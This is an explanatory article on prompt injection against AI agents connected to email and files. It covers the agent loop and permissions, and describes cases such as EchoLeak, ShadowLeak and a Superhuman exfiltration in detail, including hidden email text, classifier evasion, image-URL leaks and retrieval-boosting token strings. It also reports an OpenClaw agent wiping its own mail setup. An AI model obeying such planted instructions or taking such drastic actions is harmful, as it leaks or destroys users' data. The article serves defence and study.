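# Prompt injection and other failures in AI agents connected to email and files

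## What an agent with access to mail and files can do

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent with access to a person's email and documents can sort an inbox, answer routine messages, rename files or pull figures from attachments. Software companies began building language models into mail and office programs in early 2023, and since late 2025 free software has let anyone run such an agent around the clock on a home computer.

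An agent with access to mail and files can cause harm in two main ways. In prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent carries it out. In task failure, the agent sends or deletes the wrong thing because it misread the request or lost track of it, with no attacker involved. Both happen through the same repeating cycle, which engineers call the agent loop.

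### One request, step by step

When a user types "summarise today's mail and file the invoices", the language model only receives and produces text. A separate program, the runtime, does everything else, including accessing the mailbox. The *agent loop* section of the manual for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, lists the steps as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, reply and persistence. Other agents differ in detail but follow roughly this order.

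The context is all the text the model receives at one step. The runtime builds it from the developer's standing rules (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation and the new request. OpenClaw adds "skills", packaged instructions for particular jobs, and several files from the agent's workspace. *Agents of Chaos*, an account by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues of a two-week trial of OpenClaw agents in February 2026, describes these files as containing a persona, operating instructions, notes on tools and a profile of the user. The runtime inserts the files on every turn, and the agent can rewrite any of them, including its own instructions.

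For this request, the model's first output should be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its settings, such as a search of the mailbox for messages with today's date. Nothing happens in the mailbox until the runtime reads the tool call and runs it, so the natural place for a check is just before it runs. OpenClaw lets add-on programs inspect a tool call and block it at this point. It also has approval gates for shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer directly. At an approval gate, the agent pauses, and a person must allow the action before it can proceed.

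If the runtime executes the call, it uses the user's credentials. The mail server therefore receives a valid request from a program the user has authorised, and the request looks the same whether the user wanted it, the model made a mistake or a stranger's text prompted it.

Suppose the search finds fourteen messages. The runtime adds their text to the context and runs the model again. The context then contains text from up to fourteen outside senders, alongside text from the developer and the user. The model's next tool calls open three messages with attachments and save each attachment to a folder. The runtime adds the confirmation or error from each save to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. The user sees a summary and a list of filed invoices, and the runtime stores the session for next time.

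The user wrote only seven words, so the model had to decide whether a payment reminder counted as an invoice, which folder to use, and what to do if a file with the same name already existed.

Some jobs run much longer than this one. OpenClaw's default limit on a single run is 48 hours. If the context grows too long, the runtime replaces the earlier part with an automatic summary, a step called compaction, and the model continues from that. A run can also begin without a person starting it. Shapira and colleagues describe a "heartbeat" that by default starts a turn every 30 minutes, in which the agent works through a checklist that may include answering mail. Scheduled jobs start at fixed times of day. In their trial, the agents seldom used either mechanism unless a person told them to, and people initiated most of what the agents did.

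### Permissions for mail and files

What a tool call can achieve depends on the permissions behind it. Services bundle these differently, but the usual ones are easy to list.

| Permission | Use in the invoice task | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Find and summarise today's messages | Opening older mail too, including contracts, medical letters and password-reset links |
| Draft mail | Prepare a query to a supplier | Little, until someone sends the draft |
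| Send mail | Send that query | Writing to anyone in the user's name |
| Delete mail | Clear out duplicates | Removing messages the user still needs |
| Read files | Check whether an invoice is already on file | Opening any other document within reach |
| Write files | Save the attachments | Overwriting existing files, or changing settings |
| Delete files | Remove an outdated copy | Removing originals, sometimes beyond recovery |
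| Run commands | Rename a batch of invoices at once | Whatever the user's account on that machine can do |

The task as the user phrased it needs only two of the eight permissions, reading mail and writing files to one folder. But permissions usually belong to the connection and remain after the task is done. If a user allows sending on Monday for a task that needs it, the agent can still send mail on Tuesday, when it only has to summarise.

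The ability to run commands, in the last row, can make several of the other rows meaningless. An agent with this ability can often delete a file without a "delete file" tool, and it may also find a substitute for a mail tool. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, one agent had no tool for deleting email but had unrestricted command-line access. A researcher who was not its owner told it a secret and then pressed it to delete the related email. The agent proposed several partial measures. After she had twice approved the drastic option, it reset its local email setup and so lost access to its mail, without properly verifying that the secret was gone. The lack of a delete tool had kept the agent from deleting just the one email, but did not prevent this larger loss.

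### Hosted assistants and agents on the user's own machine

A hosted assistant runs its loop on the servers of the company that offers it. It reaches the user's mail through a connector, a link to an outside account that the user switches on. Many connectors rely on OAuth, a standard that lets the mail or calendar provider issue a token, which is a credential that gives another program limited access to the account without the password. Shapira and colleagues give the example of read-only access to a Google Calendar. With such a token, Google rejects a tool call to cancel a meeting, whatever the model produced.

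The company that runs a hosted assistant also decides when the assistant pauses. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says the company often designs its agents to wait for the user's confirmation before sending an email or completing a purchase. A hosted assistant can't read documents on the user's laptop unless the user uploads them, connects the storage that holds them or installs a companion program that can access them.

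OpenClaw is the best-known agent of the other kind. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 as Warelay. It was later called Clawdbot and Moltbot, names that appear in documents from early 2026, and became OpenClaw at the end of that January. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software's weaknesses, reports that it had more than 330,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

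The user writes to the agent through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. A program on the user's machine, the gateway, receives the message and passes it to the language model the user has chosen. OpenClaw supports models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others. Many installations are only partly local, because the loop and the tools run on the user's machine but the model runs on a provider's servers. Those servers receive the text of the user's mail at every step that includes it.

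Shapira and colleagues note that an OpenClaw agent on a personal machine has access by default to all the files, credentials and services on it. In January 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) stated that the assistant could execute arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and send messages, and that no set-up is perfectly secure. By late February the developers had added a warning at the top of the document that the software assumes one trusted operator per gateway and offers no secure boundary between hostile users who share an agent. Even if an owner heeds that warning and lets nobody else talk to the agent, it will still receive text written by strangers once the owner connects a mailbox.

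The same software can have a much narrower reach if the owner sets it up differently. Shapira and colleagues ran each agent on a separate virtual machine in the cloud, with its own email account, to keep it off the researchers' personal computers. Within those machines, they did not restrict the agents' tools, and they gave some agents administrator rights. A hosted assistant with every connector switched on may well have access to more of a person's information than an OpenClaw agent confined in this way, because exposure depends more on the accounts, folders and commands available to an agent than on which product it is.

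### Prompt injection and task failure

Prompt injection is text from a third party, placed where the agent will read it, that makes the agent do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI likewise describes the misleading text as coming from someone who is neither the user nor the AI. In the invoice example, one of the fourteen emails might contain a genuine-looking bill followed by a planted instruction, a passage that tells the agent to forward the other invoices to an outside address. This can work because the model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process as one run of text. Web pages, shared documents and the output of other tools can also carry planted instructions.

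OpenAI compares the attack to phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks a person into giving something away. The method is similar, but here the agent reads the message, and the owner of the mailbox may never open the email that caused the damage.

A task failure is a harmful or useless result that nobody tried to cause. On the same morning, with fourteen honest emails, the agent might save a new invoice over last month's because both files have the same name. Shapira and colleagues ran into a mild case during setup. They told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same messages repeatedly because the instruction had no stopping condition. They first had the agent devise its own way of tracking earlier replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail. Getting the instruction right took several days. Wang and colleagues, who study security, also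 list failures in the model's reasoning, along with prompt injection and malicious skills, as causes of unintended operations and exposed data.

### Jailbreaking

When someone plants an instruction in an email, a form of prompt injection, the user is the victim. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get round the rules set by the model's maker. A jailbreaker might wrap a forbidden request in a fictional scenario where no restrictions apply, or ask the model to simulate a "developer mode".

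Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, published a post headed "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" because he kept seeing people use the first term for the second (Willison, 2024). He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins a trusted prompt from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere, a test that *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. His definition is a little wider than the one above, since the untrusted text may also come from the application's own user.

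The term "prompt injection" has no settled meaning. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of it. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* distinguishes a direct form, where the user's own input alters the model's behaviour, from an indirect form, where the text comes from an external source. For an agent connected to someone's mail, the indirect form is the pressing one, because an attacker without access to the chat window can still use it.

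Training a model to refuse requests for dangerous content may stop many jailbreaks, but it may not stop a prompt injection that tells an agent to forward an invoice. Users ask for this every day, and the injected request is wrong only because of who made it.

### Where the term came from

The name "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a sentence that itself contained an order to output something else, and the model followed the order. Willison (2022) proposed the name the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took it from SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a carelessly written program pastes a visitor's typed text into a database command, and text of the right shape becomes part of the command. Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva,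 with coining the term earlier, on 13 May 2022. The security company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI ten days before that. All of these early cases concerned text that someone typed or pasted into an application. In February 2023 Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker who need not be the one at the prompt leaves text where an application will later retrieve it. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications that they had built on GPT-4. They also named as a target a kind of personal assistant that was then only beginning to exist, which reads a user's email, has access to personal data and can send email of its own.

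## How text in an email or file takes control of an agent

When an agent obeys a planted instruction, the software around the model has usually worked as intended. If a user asks for a summary of an email, for example, the runtime has to fetch the email and put its text into the model's context. The problem starts when the model produces its output from everything in that context, including the planted instruction.

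### One stream of tokens

A language model receives its whole context, including the user's request and any email it reads, as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates a likely next token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. It produces tool calls the same way.

In the invoice example, if one of the fourteen emails contains an order to forward the invoices, the model processes that order in the same computation as the user's request. Whether the model acts on it depends on how strongly its training and the rest of the context discourage it from doing so.

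*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the model's first step, converting each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. A standard model has one embedding per token, so the word "forward" starts out as the same numbers whether the user or a stranger typed it. The model has to infer from the surrounding text whether the word is an instruction to follow or only text to process.

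A model relies mainly on role labels to tell which text it should take instructions from. Developers wrap each part of the context in special markers that identify it as system, user, assistant or tool text. An email fetched by the agent is labeled as tool text, which should mean that the model can use the content but must not follow instructions in it. However, the markers are also tokens, and the model learned in training to treat text differently based on them. Companies strengthen this behavior by training models to rank instructions by role, but no separate mechanism inside the model stops tool text from influencing the next action.

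The habit can be weak. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models represent the role labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label itself. For any token, the probe gives the probability that the model represents it as user text, which they call "Userness".

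Next they took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages under the tool label, where a fetched email would sit. Text worded like a user's request still registered mostly as a user's request. Across four models, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the matching score for tool text never exceeded 20%. Userness should have dropped to about zero if the label determined how the models classified the text.

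The Userness score also predicted whether agents would obey a planted command. Ye and colleagues put the same command, to send a private file to an outside server, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the wording around it. In 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The researchers probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the largest commercial models may keep roles apart better.

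A planted instruction also gets more than one chance to work, because the runtime normally keeps earlier tool results in the context and the model processes them again at every step. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined this using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. In runs with four rounds of tool use, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the planted text arrived in the first round, 15% in the second and 6% in the third. None succeeded in the fourth, as expected, because the agent made no further tool calls that an attack could misuse. The runs in each group may have differed in other ways, so early arrival might not explain the whole gap.

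### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and the comparison suggests that a similar cure should exist. Suppose a company's website has a box for looking up invoices by supplier, and the program behind it pastes the visitor's text between two quotation marks in a database command. A visitor can type a quotation mark followed by some database code. The quotation mark ends the supplier's name early, so the database runs the rest as part of the command and may return every supplier's invoices.

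Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database treats that text as a name to look up, even if it contains code, so it searches for a supplier with that name and finds none. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* says that all the SQL code stays within the application.

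David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues against relying on the comparison with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. A database engine executes instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model has no such separation, he argues, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiter's program that uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, the model may follow it, even though the program supplied the CV only as material to assess.

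Developers can't simply add the equivalent of a parameterised query to a language model. A database can keep a visitor's text separate from its commands because it never has to interpret that text. A model that summarises an email must let the email's content shape its output, and an attacker's order reaches the output by the same route. Ordinary language also has no symbol that marks where a description ends and an order begins. A model could report "Please send the signed copy to our Leeds office" as the sender's request or act on it as an order.

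Zverev and colleagues tried to build a firmer separation between instructions and data into the model itself. In their design, a token in data gets a different embedding from the same token in an instruction. They make the data embedding by splitting the original list of numbers into pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees. The program that assembles the context selects which tokens to rotate, so nothing an outsider writes in an email can change which embeddings its tokens get. This suits an email program, which can identify in advance which text came from a message.

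Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters in this design, without showing them any attacks. Compared with standard models given the same training, the average success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. Many attacks still succeeded, even though the tests used single exchanges, which are simpler than an agent's long runs. The rotation reliably marks a token's status, but the network still has to learn how to use that mark, whereas a database always treats the values in a parameterised query as data.

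Role labels have some effect on whether a model treats text as data or instructions, and rotated embeddings have more, but both only shift probabilities. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with extensive privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the damage. If they don't, he expects prompt injection to follow the same pattern as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and before most of those sites had protection.

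### Extra tool calls and altered arguments

A planted instruction that influences the model can make the agent call a tool the task did not need, or change the arguments of a call the agent would have made anyway. Arguments are the values passed to a tool, such as the recipient and text of an email.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a control-flow attack. In its example, a user asks for a summary of some emails and the agent then calls a payment tool. In a data-flow attack, the attacker needs only the tools the task already uses. A user might ask an agent to summarise a document and publish the result, and the agent publishes text the attacker chose. Wen and colleagues make the same distinction and point out that a single attack can combine the two.

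An injection that changes the arguments of a tool call is harder to block than one that adds a new call. An agent that summarizes email needs only permission to read it, so the user or the runtime can withhold the payment tool. An injected order to send money then fails even if the agent tries to follow it. This defense does not work when the task requires the tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoices, and one email contains a planted passage that substitutes a different bank account. The agent calls the payment tool once, as the user asked, with the right amount but the wrong account number.

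A rule against taking tool-call arguments from outside text would not work either, because account numbers normally come from invoices. In legitimate use, as He and colleagues observe, a tool call is caused mainly by the user's request, and the outside text mostly supplies evidence and details. An attacker who only wants to change a detail is therefore using email the way legitimate senders routinely do.

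The user can also let outside text set the agent's tasks, rather than just supply details for them. He and colleagues discuss a user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that other people can edit. An attacker then only has to add an item to the list, and the agent will be following the user's instructions when it carries that item out. They exclude this case from the attacks their defence is meant to stop. They contrast it with a request to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page's language may properly determine which of the two gets the email, but nothing on the page has the authority to make the agent write to Carol.

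So the line between instruction and data depends partly on what the user meant to delegate, which the user rarely spells out. A programmer who writes a parameterised query knows in advance which part is the command and which is data, while someone who types "deal with my email" has not decided which text in those emails the agent should treat as instructions.

### From crude commands to ordinary office requests

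Early attacks were often as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to any AI agent that visited it, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Models with no training on such attacks would often comply. Later models resist them better, and OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks on real systems have moved towards social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving up information or access.

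He and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested defences. Many defences cut the success rate of attacks using the stock phrase "Ignore previous instructions" to nearly zero, but gave limited protection against text that looked like part of a routine workflow. One passage that got past a defence called PromptArmor contained no phrase that a filter would recognise as an attack. It presented data theft as a company procedure in which, after a new colleague joins, someone must collect the messages from the firm's chat channels and send them off for an audit.

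Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist planted instructions mostly because the text resembles attacks from their training. That resistance fails once someone words the attack differently. A model that correctly registered the text as coming from a tool should resist it however it was worded. If they are right, one would expect attackers to imitate ordinary messages, such as those from a human resources department.

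Filters outside the model have a similar difficulty. Some companies sell an "AI firewall", a program that classifies incoming text as safe or malicious before the agent reads it. OpenAI says these filters usually miss fully developed attacks because recognising one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary background. For example, an email about a compliance check looks suspicious only to someone who knows the company has no such check.

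### The 2025 email example

To illustrate the change, OpenAI reprinted part of an email that outside security researchers had reported to it in 2025 as an attack on ChatGPT. After a pleasantry, the email mentions a meeting the previous week at which the recipient supposedly asked for material about a restructuring. It then lists a few tasks. Two are harmless and concern job descriptions and budgets. Another is to find an employee's full name and address in the recipient's mailbox.

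The next part of the email is written for the recipient's AI assistant. It claims that the assistant is fully authorised to retrieve and process employee profiles, and tells it to submit the name and address to a supposed compliance system. The address given for that system belonged to the attacker.

Each part supplies something the attack needs. The business setting makes the email relevant to a search for staff matters, so the agent has a reason to use it. The claimed authorisation stands in for permission the user never gave. The destination gives the agent a harmless-sounding place to send the private data.

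In OpenAI's testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one user prompt, which asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and check every source that could supply information about a new employee process. Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that searches for several minutes and writes a report. The prompt helped the attacker because it covered the same topic as the email and asked the agent to follow up every source. A narrower request might have produced a different rate, so the 50% figure is weak evidence of how often such emails succeed in general.

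*ShadowLeak* describes how researchers at the security company Radware arrived at the text. Their first version asked the agent outright to send personal data to an outside address, and it refused. A second version, disguised as a request from the user, also failed. A plausible story was evidently not enough by itself, as the email that eventually worked combined the office setting with false reassurances, a warning that the report would otherwise be deficient, and instructions tailored to the agent's web-browsing tool.

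Radware claims a 100% success rate in repeated tests, twice OpenAI's figure. Neither company explains the gap. Radware had several working variants of the email, and OpenAI may have tested a different variant or a different version of the product. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and says OpenAI fixed it in early August, so both figures describe a system that has since changed.

This attack is hard to classify as either an extra call or an altered argument. The agent visited a web address that it would not otherwise have visited, but it used a browsing tool that a research task plausibly needed anyway. Removing that tool would have stopped the theft, but it would also have stopped much of the research.

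### Hidden text and mail that nobody opens

The recipient might have read Radware's email and become suspicious. An attacker can reduce that risk by hiding the instruction. Most emails can carry HTML, the formatting code of web pages, and Radware lists tiny type, white text on a white background and layout tricks as ways to hide words from the reader. The words are still in the message, and if the runtime passes the model the text without its formatting, the model can't tell white text from black.

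Attackers can also hide text in other formats. Radware mentions the metadata of PDF and Word files (descriptive information that most readers never open) and hidden HTML in calendar invitations. Attackers can also rely on people not reading a whole email. In an example OpenAI published in December 2025, the planted text was below the email's signature, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

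That example came from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had trained a model to invent attacks, and one of them planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI used this attack to train a more resistant version, and The Decoder reports that the updated agent notices the planted text and asks the user how to proceed.

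The user in that example never had to open the malicious email. Security researchers call such attacks "zero-click", and Radware uses the term for its own attack. But in both cases the user still had to start a task that led the agent to the message. In a more open-ended example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to respond to the emails that came in overnight, and the agent shares bank statements with one of the senders.

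An agent that checks mail on a schedule reads a malicious email without being asked to, so the sender only has to know the owner's email address and wait. Suppose OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeat includes checking mail, and a malicious email arrives at 2:10 a.m. The agent reads it at 2:30, and the model's next tool call may already follow the planted instruction. If that call needs no approval, the runtime executes it while the owner is asleep.

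### Is it social engineering?

In November 2025 OpenAI defined prompt injection as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". A month later it compared the problem to scams on the web and said neither was likely ever to be fully "solved". The March 2026 article extends the comparison to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker and succeed, so the employer caps refunds and flags suspicious messages to limit the loss from any one lie. OpenAI wants designers to treat an agent the same way and to ask what controls they would put on a person in the same job.

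The Decoder, responding to the December article, called the comparison between prompt injection and phishing misleading. It argued that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in models, which can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. Training can make people more careful, but the company that makes a model has to fix the model's flaw. The Decoder worried that likening the two shifts responsibility to users, or makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do too.

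Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, supports part of this objection without mentioning OpenAI's comparison. A drive-through worker who hears an order for a cheeseburger followed by a demand for the contents of the cash drawer will not hand over the money. The worker considers who is asking and what is normal in the job, and has what the essay calls an "interruption reflex", a tendency to stop when something seems off. Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models reduce all of this context to tokens. They acknowledge that people get fooled too, citing a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. They also leave open how much of the models' weakness is inherent and how much comes from how companies train them.

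The measurements by Ye and colleagues are the best evidence for the objection. A bookkeeper who pays a fraudulent invoice knows that it came from outside but wrongly believes what it says. The models in that study often made a different mistake, registering outside text as though the user had written it. Advice to distrust strangers might help the bookkeeper, but it is less useful to a model that has mistaken a stranger's text for the user's.

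OpenAI's comparison still fits some attacks well. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would ignore every instruction in an email. But if a user asked it to pay an invoice, it would still take the account number from the document, and that number could be false. Such an attack would work by deception alone, and the model would need the same help as the bookkeeper, such as a way to confirm the number with the supplier.

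David C, who thinks the flaw lies in the technology, and OpenAI, which compares prompt injection to fraud, both advise designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to restrict what the agent can do when that happens. Sources differ more on what to expect from better models. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent would, but says using one may not always be feasible or affordable. Schneier and Raghavan say they don't know whether a language model that takes trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel can be made immune to prompt injection.

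## How a planted instruction turns into stolen, altered or deleted data

Once a model accepts a planted instruction, the damage depends on what the agent can reach and do. In the invoice example, the instruction to forward the invoices fails if the agent cannot send anything out. If the agent has full use of the mailbox, it can forward the invoices within seconds, along with anything else the attacker requested.

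### Sources and sinks

OpenAI examines attacks on ChatGPT with source-and-sink analysis, an older technique from software security. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way for an outsider to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability of the agent that becomes dangerous under that influence. In the invoice task, the inbox is a source because anyone who knows the address can put text there. The tool that saves attachments is a sink because it can overwrite files.

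How dangerous a tool is depends on what else is in the agent's context. Opening a web page reveals little if the context contains nothing private. Once the agent has read the owner's bank statements, opening a page can send an account number to whoever runs the site, because the web address can contain the number. A designer therefore has to trace the paths from each source to each sink. In a mail agent those paths are short, because the agent may read a stranger's email at one step and call a tool at the next, with the owner's private mail already in the context.

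OpenAI says most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT are attempts to make the assistant send secret information from a conversation to a third party. It says most of the cases it knows of fail because the model refuses.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) gives users a simpler test for this kind of theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. The untrusted content is the source and the external communication is the sink.

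An agent that can read and send mail has all three by default: access to private data in the mailbox, exposure to text written by strangers, and a way to communicate externally. Willison imagines an email that tells the agent to forward the owner's password-reset messages to an attacker and then delete them from the inbox. The agent could do this without any other account or tool.

An assistant that can only read mail and answer in a chat window may still have a way to leak that mail. Willison's third ingredient, a way to send data out, includes any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image or shows the user a link to click.

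Willison's trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, but other kinds of harm require fewer conditions. An agent can follow a planted instruction to delete a folder even if it has no way to send data out and the folder contains nothing private. A user who checked only for the trifecta might wrongly conclude that an agent with no internet access, but full rights to edit and delete the family photographs, could safely read untrusted documents.

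| Outcome | What the agent must be able to do | Outward channel needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen mail or files | Send mail, request web addresses, display images or share files | Yes |
| False summary | Answer the user | No |
| Altered or deleted files | Write or delete | No |
| Commands run on the machine | Use a command line or run code | No, though a command may open one |
| False memory | Write to its own stored notes | No |
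| Spread to other agents | Send messages or pass on results | Yes, at least to the next agent |

### Getting the email into the context

A planted email has no effect until the runtime includes it in the model's input. This happens automatically with an agent that reads every new message. An assistant that answers questions about a large mailbox usually searches it first, so most messages never reach the model.

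In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied how an attacker gets past that search. In the systems they tested, an embedding model converts the user's question and each stored document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then scores each document from −1 to 1 by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the direction of its vector matches that of the question's vector. The highest-scoring documents go into the context. The researchers mostly used the top five.

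Across 11 standard document collections, ordinary planted text never scored high enough in the search to reach the model when users asked natural questions. The researchers then added a short string of tokens to the start of the text. They found the string by sampling many candidates and repeatedly favouring those that scored best for a particular question. With as few as ten extra tokens, the search almost always retrieved the planted text. Finding the string cost as little as $0.21 per question on OpenAI's embedding models.

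The attacker did not need to see the mailbox, but needed to predict what the user would ask and have access to the embedding model. In one test, a user asked about a common work topic, and the mailbox already held many legitimate emails about it. A single planted email led a group of agents running GPT-4o to send out SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to other computers, in about 80% of trials. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so that rate may not hold for newer models. Retrieval happens before the main model receives any emails, so a better model would not by itself prevent the planted email from being retrieved.

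### How stolen data leaves

The simplest way to steal data through an agent is to have the agent email it out. Bansal's *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration* describes a demonstration by the security company Varonis in which one crafted message could get an OpenClaw agent to forward customer data and mock login credentials for Amazon's cloud service to an outside address. The owner can find the forwarded email in the sent folder unless the agent also deletes it.

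Web requests are less visible. Anything that loads from the web can carry data out, including an image in the assistant's answer, because the browser fetches images without waiting for a click. Developers can restrict this with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load material. The list only works if no site on it will pass data to an outsider, and one did in a case Willison describes in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. When a user asked the Superhuman mail assistant to summarise recent messages, a planted instruction made it submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some with financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form there stores any data included in the image request. Superhuman issued a fix.

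An attacker may be able to steal documents without moving them, by changing only who can open them. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's browser agent that started with a friendly-looking email in the victim's Gmail inbox. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker could silently share every file in the victim's Google Drive with their own account.

Zenity also took over Slack and X accounts in its tests. The attacker starts a sign-in or password reset, and the agent watches Gmail for the verification code and sends it to the attacker. A filter for large data transfers would be unlikely to detect a code of a few digits. Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label that bug-reporting programmes generally use for findings that do not need an immediate fix.

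### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and Teams chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. One of them, Ravia (2025), describes the attack in detail in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) did not reproduce the attack, but their later case study, *EchoLeak*, adds a timeline from public documents.

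The attacker emails an employee instructions intended for Copilot. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier meant to catch prompt injections, but researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. They also made the email long, split it into sections on common office subjects, such as leave and staff training, and repeated the instructions in each section. Copilot was therefore likely to retrieve the instructions when the employee asked about any of those subjects.

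**Agent action.** The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The email contains instructions to put the most sensitive information in Copilot's context into a web address and, supposedly for compliance reasons, not to mention the email in the answer.

Copilot could not send mail, so the researchers used its answer to get the data out. Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites from answers, but it missed a less common format in which the address sits apart from the link text. The employee still had to click the link, so the researchers switched to an image in the same format, which the browser would load automatically. Copilot's content security policy then blocked the attacker's site, but it allowed Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any outside address passed to it. The browser contacted that service,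 which sent the data to the attacker.

Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked this way, including the chat history and the documents it had fetched. Ravia says his team knows of no administrator setting or user behaviour that could have prevented it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. It published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and links of the overlooked type from outside content.

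EchoLeak was a research demonstration. Microsoft told the researchers that no customers were affected, and nobody has produced evidence of a criminal using it. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, and say such attacks were largely theoretical before. That is hard to reconcile with Willison's list of fourteen earlier cases in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, beginning in April 2023. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or limited what an attacker could take, while EchoLeak had neither limitation.

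### ShadowLeak

Radware's ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT Deep Research also began with an email and ended with a web request. The agent itself sent that request from OpenAI's servers by opening the attacker's address, whereas in EchoLeak the employee's browser sent it.

Radware argues that this makes the theft harder to catch. A company that monitors its employees' computers and network still can't see a request that starts inside OpenAI's systems. The user sees nothing either, since no link or image has to appear in the report. OpenAI limited which sites could supply images for ChatGPT to display, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the Deep Research agent could open.

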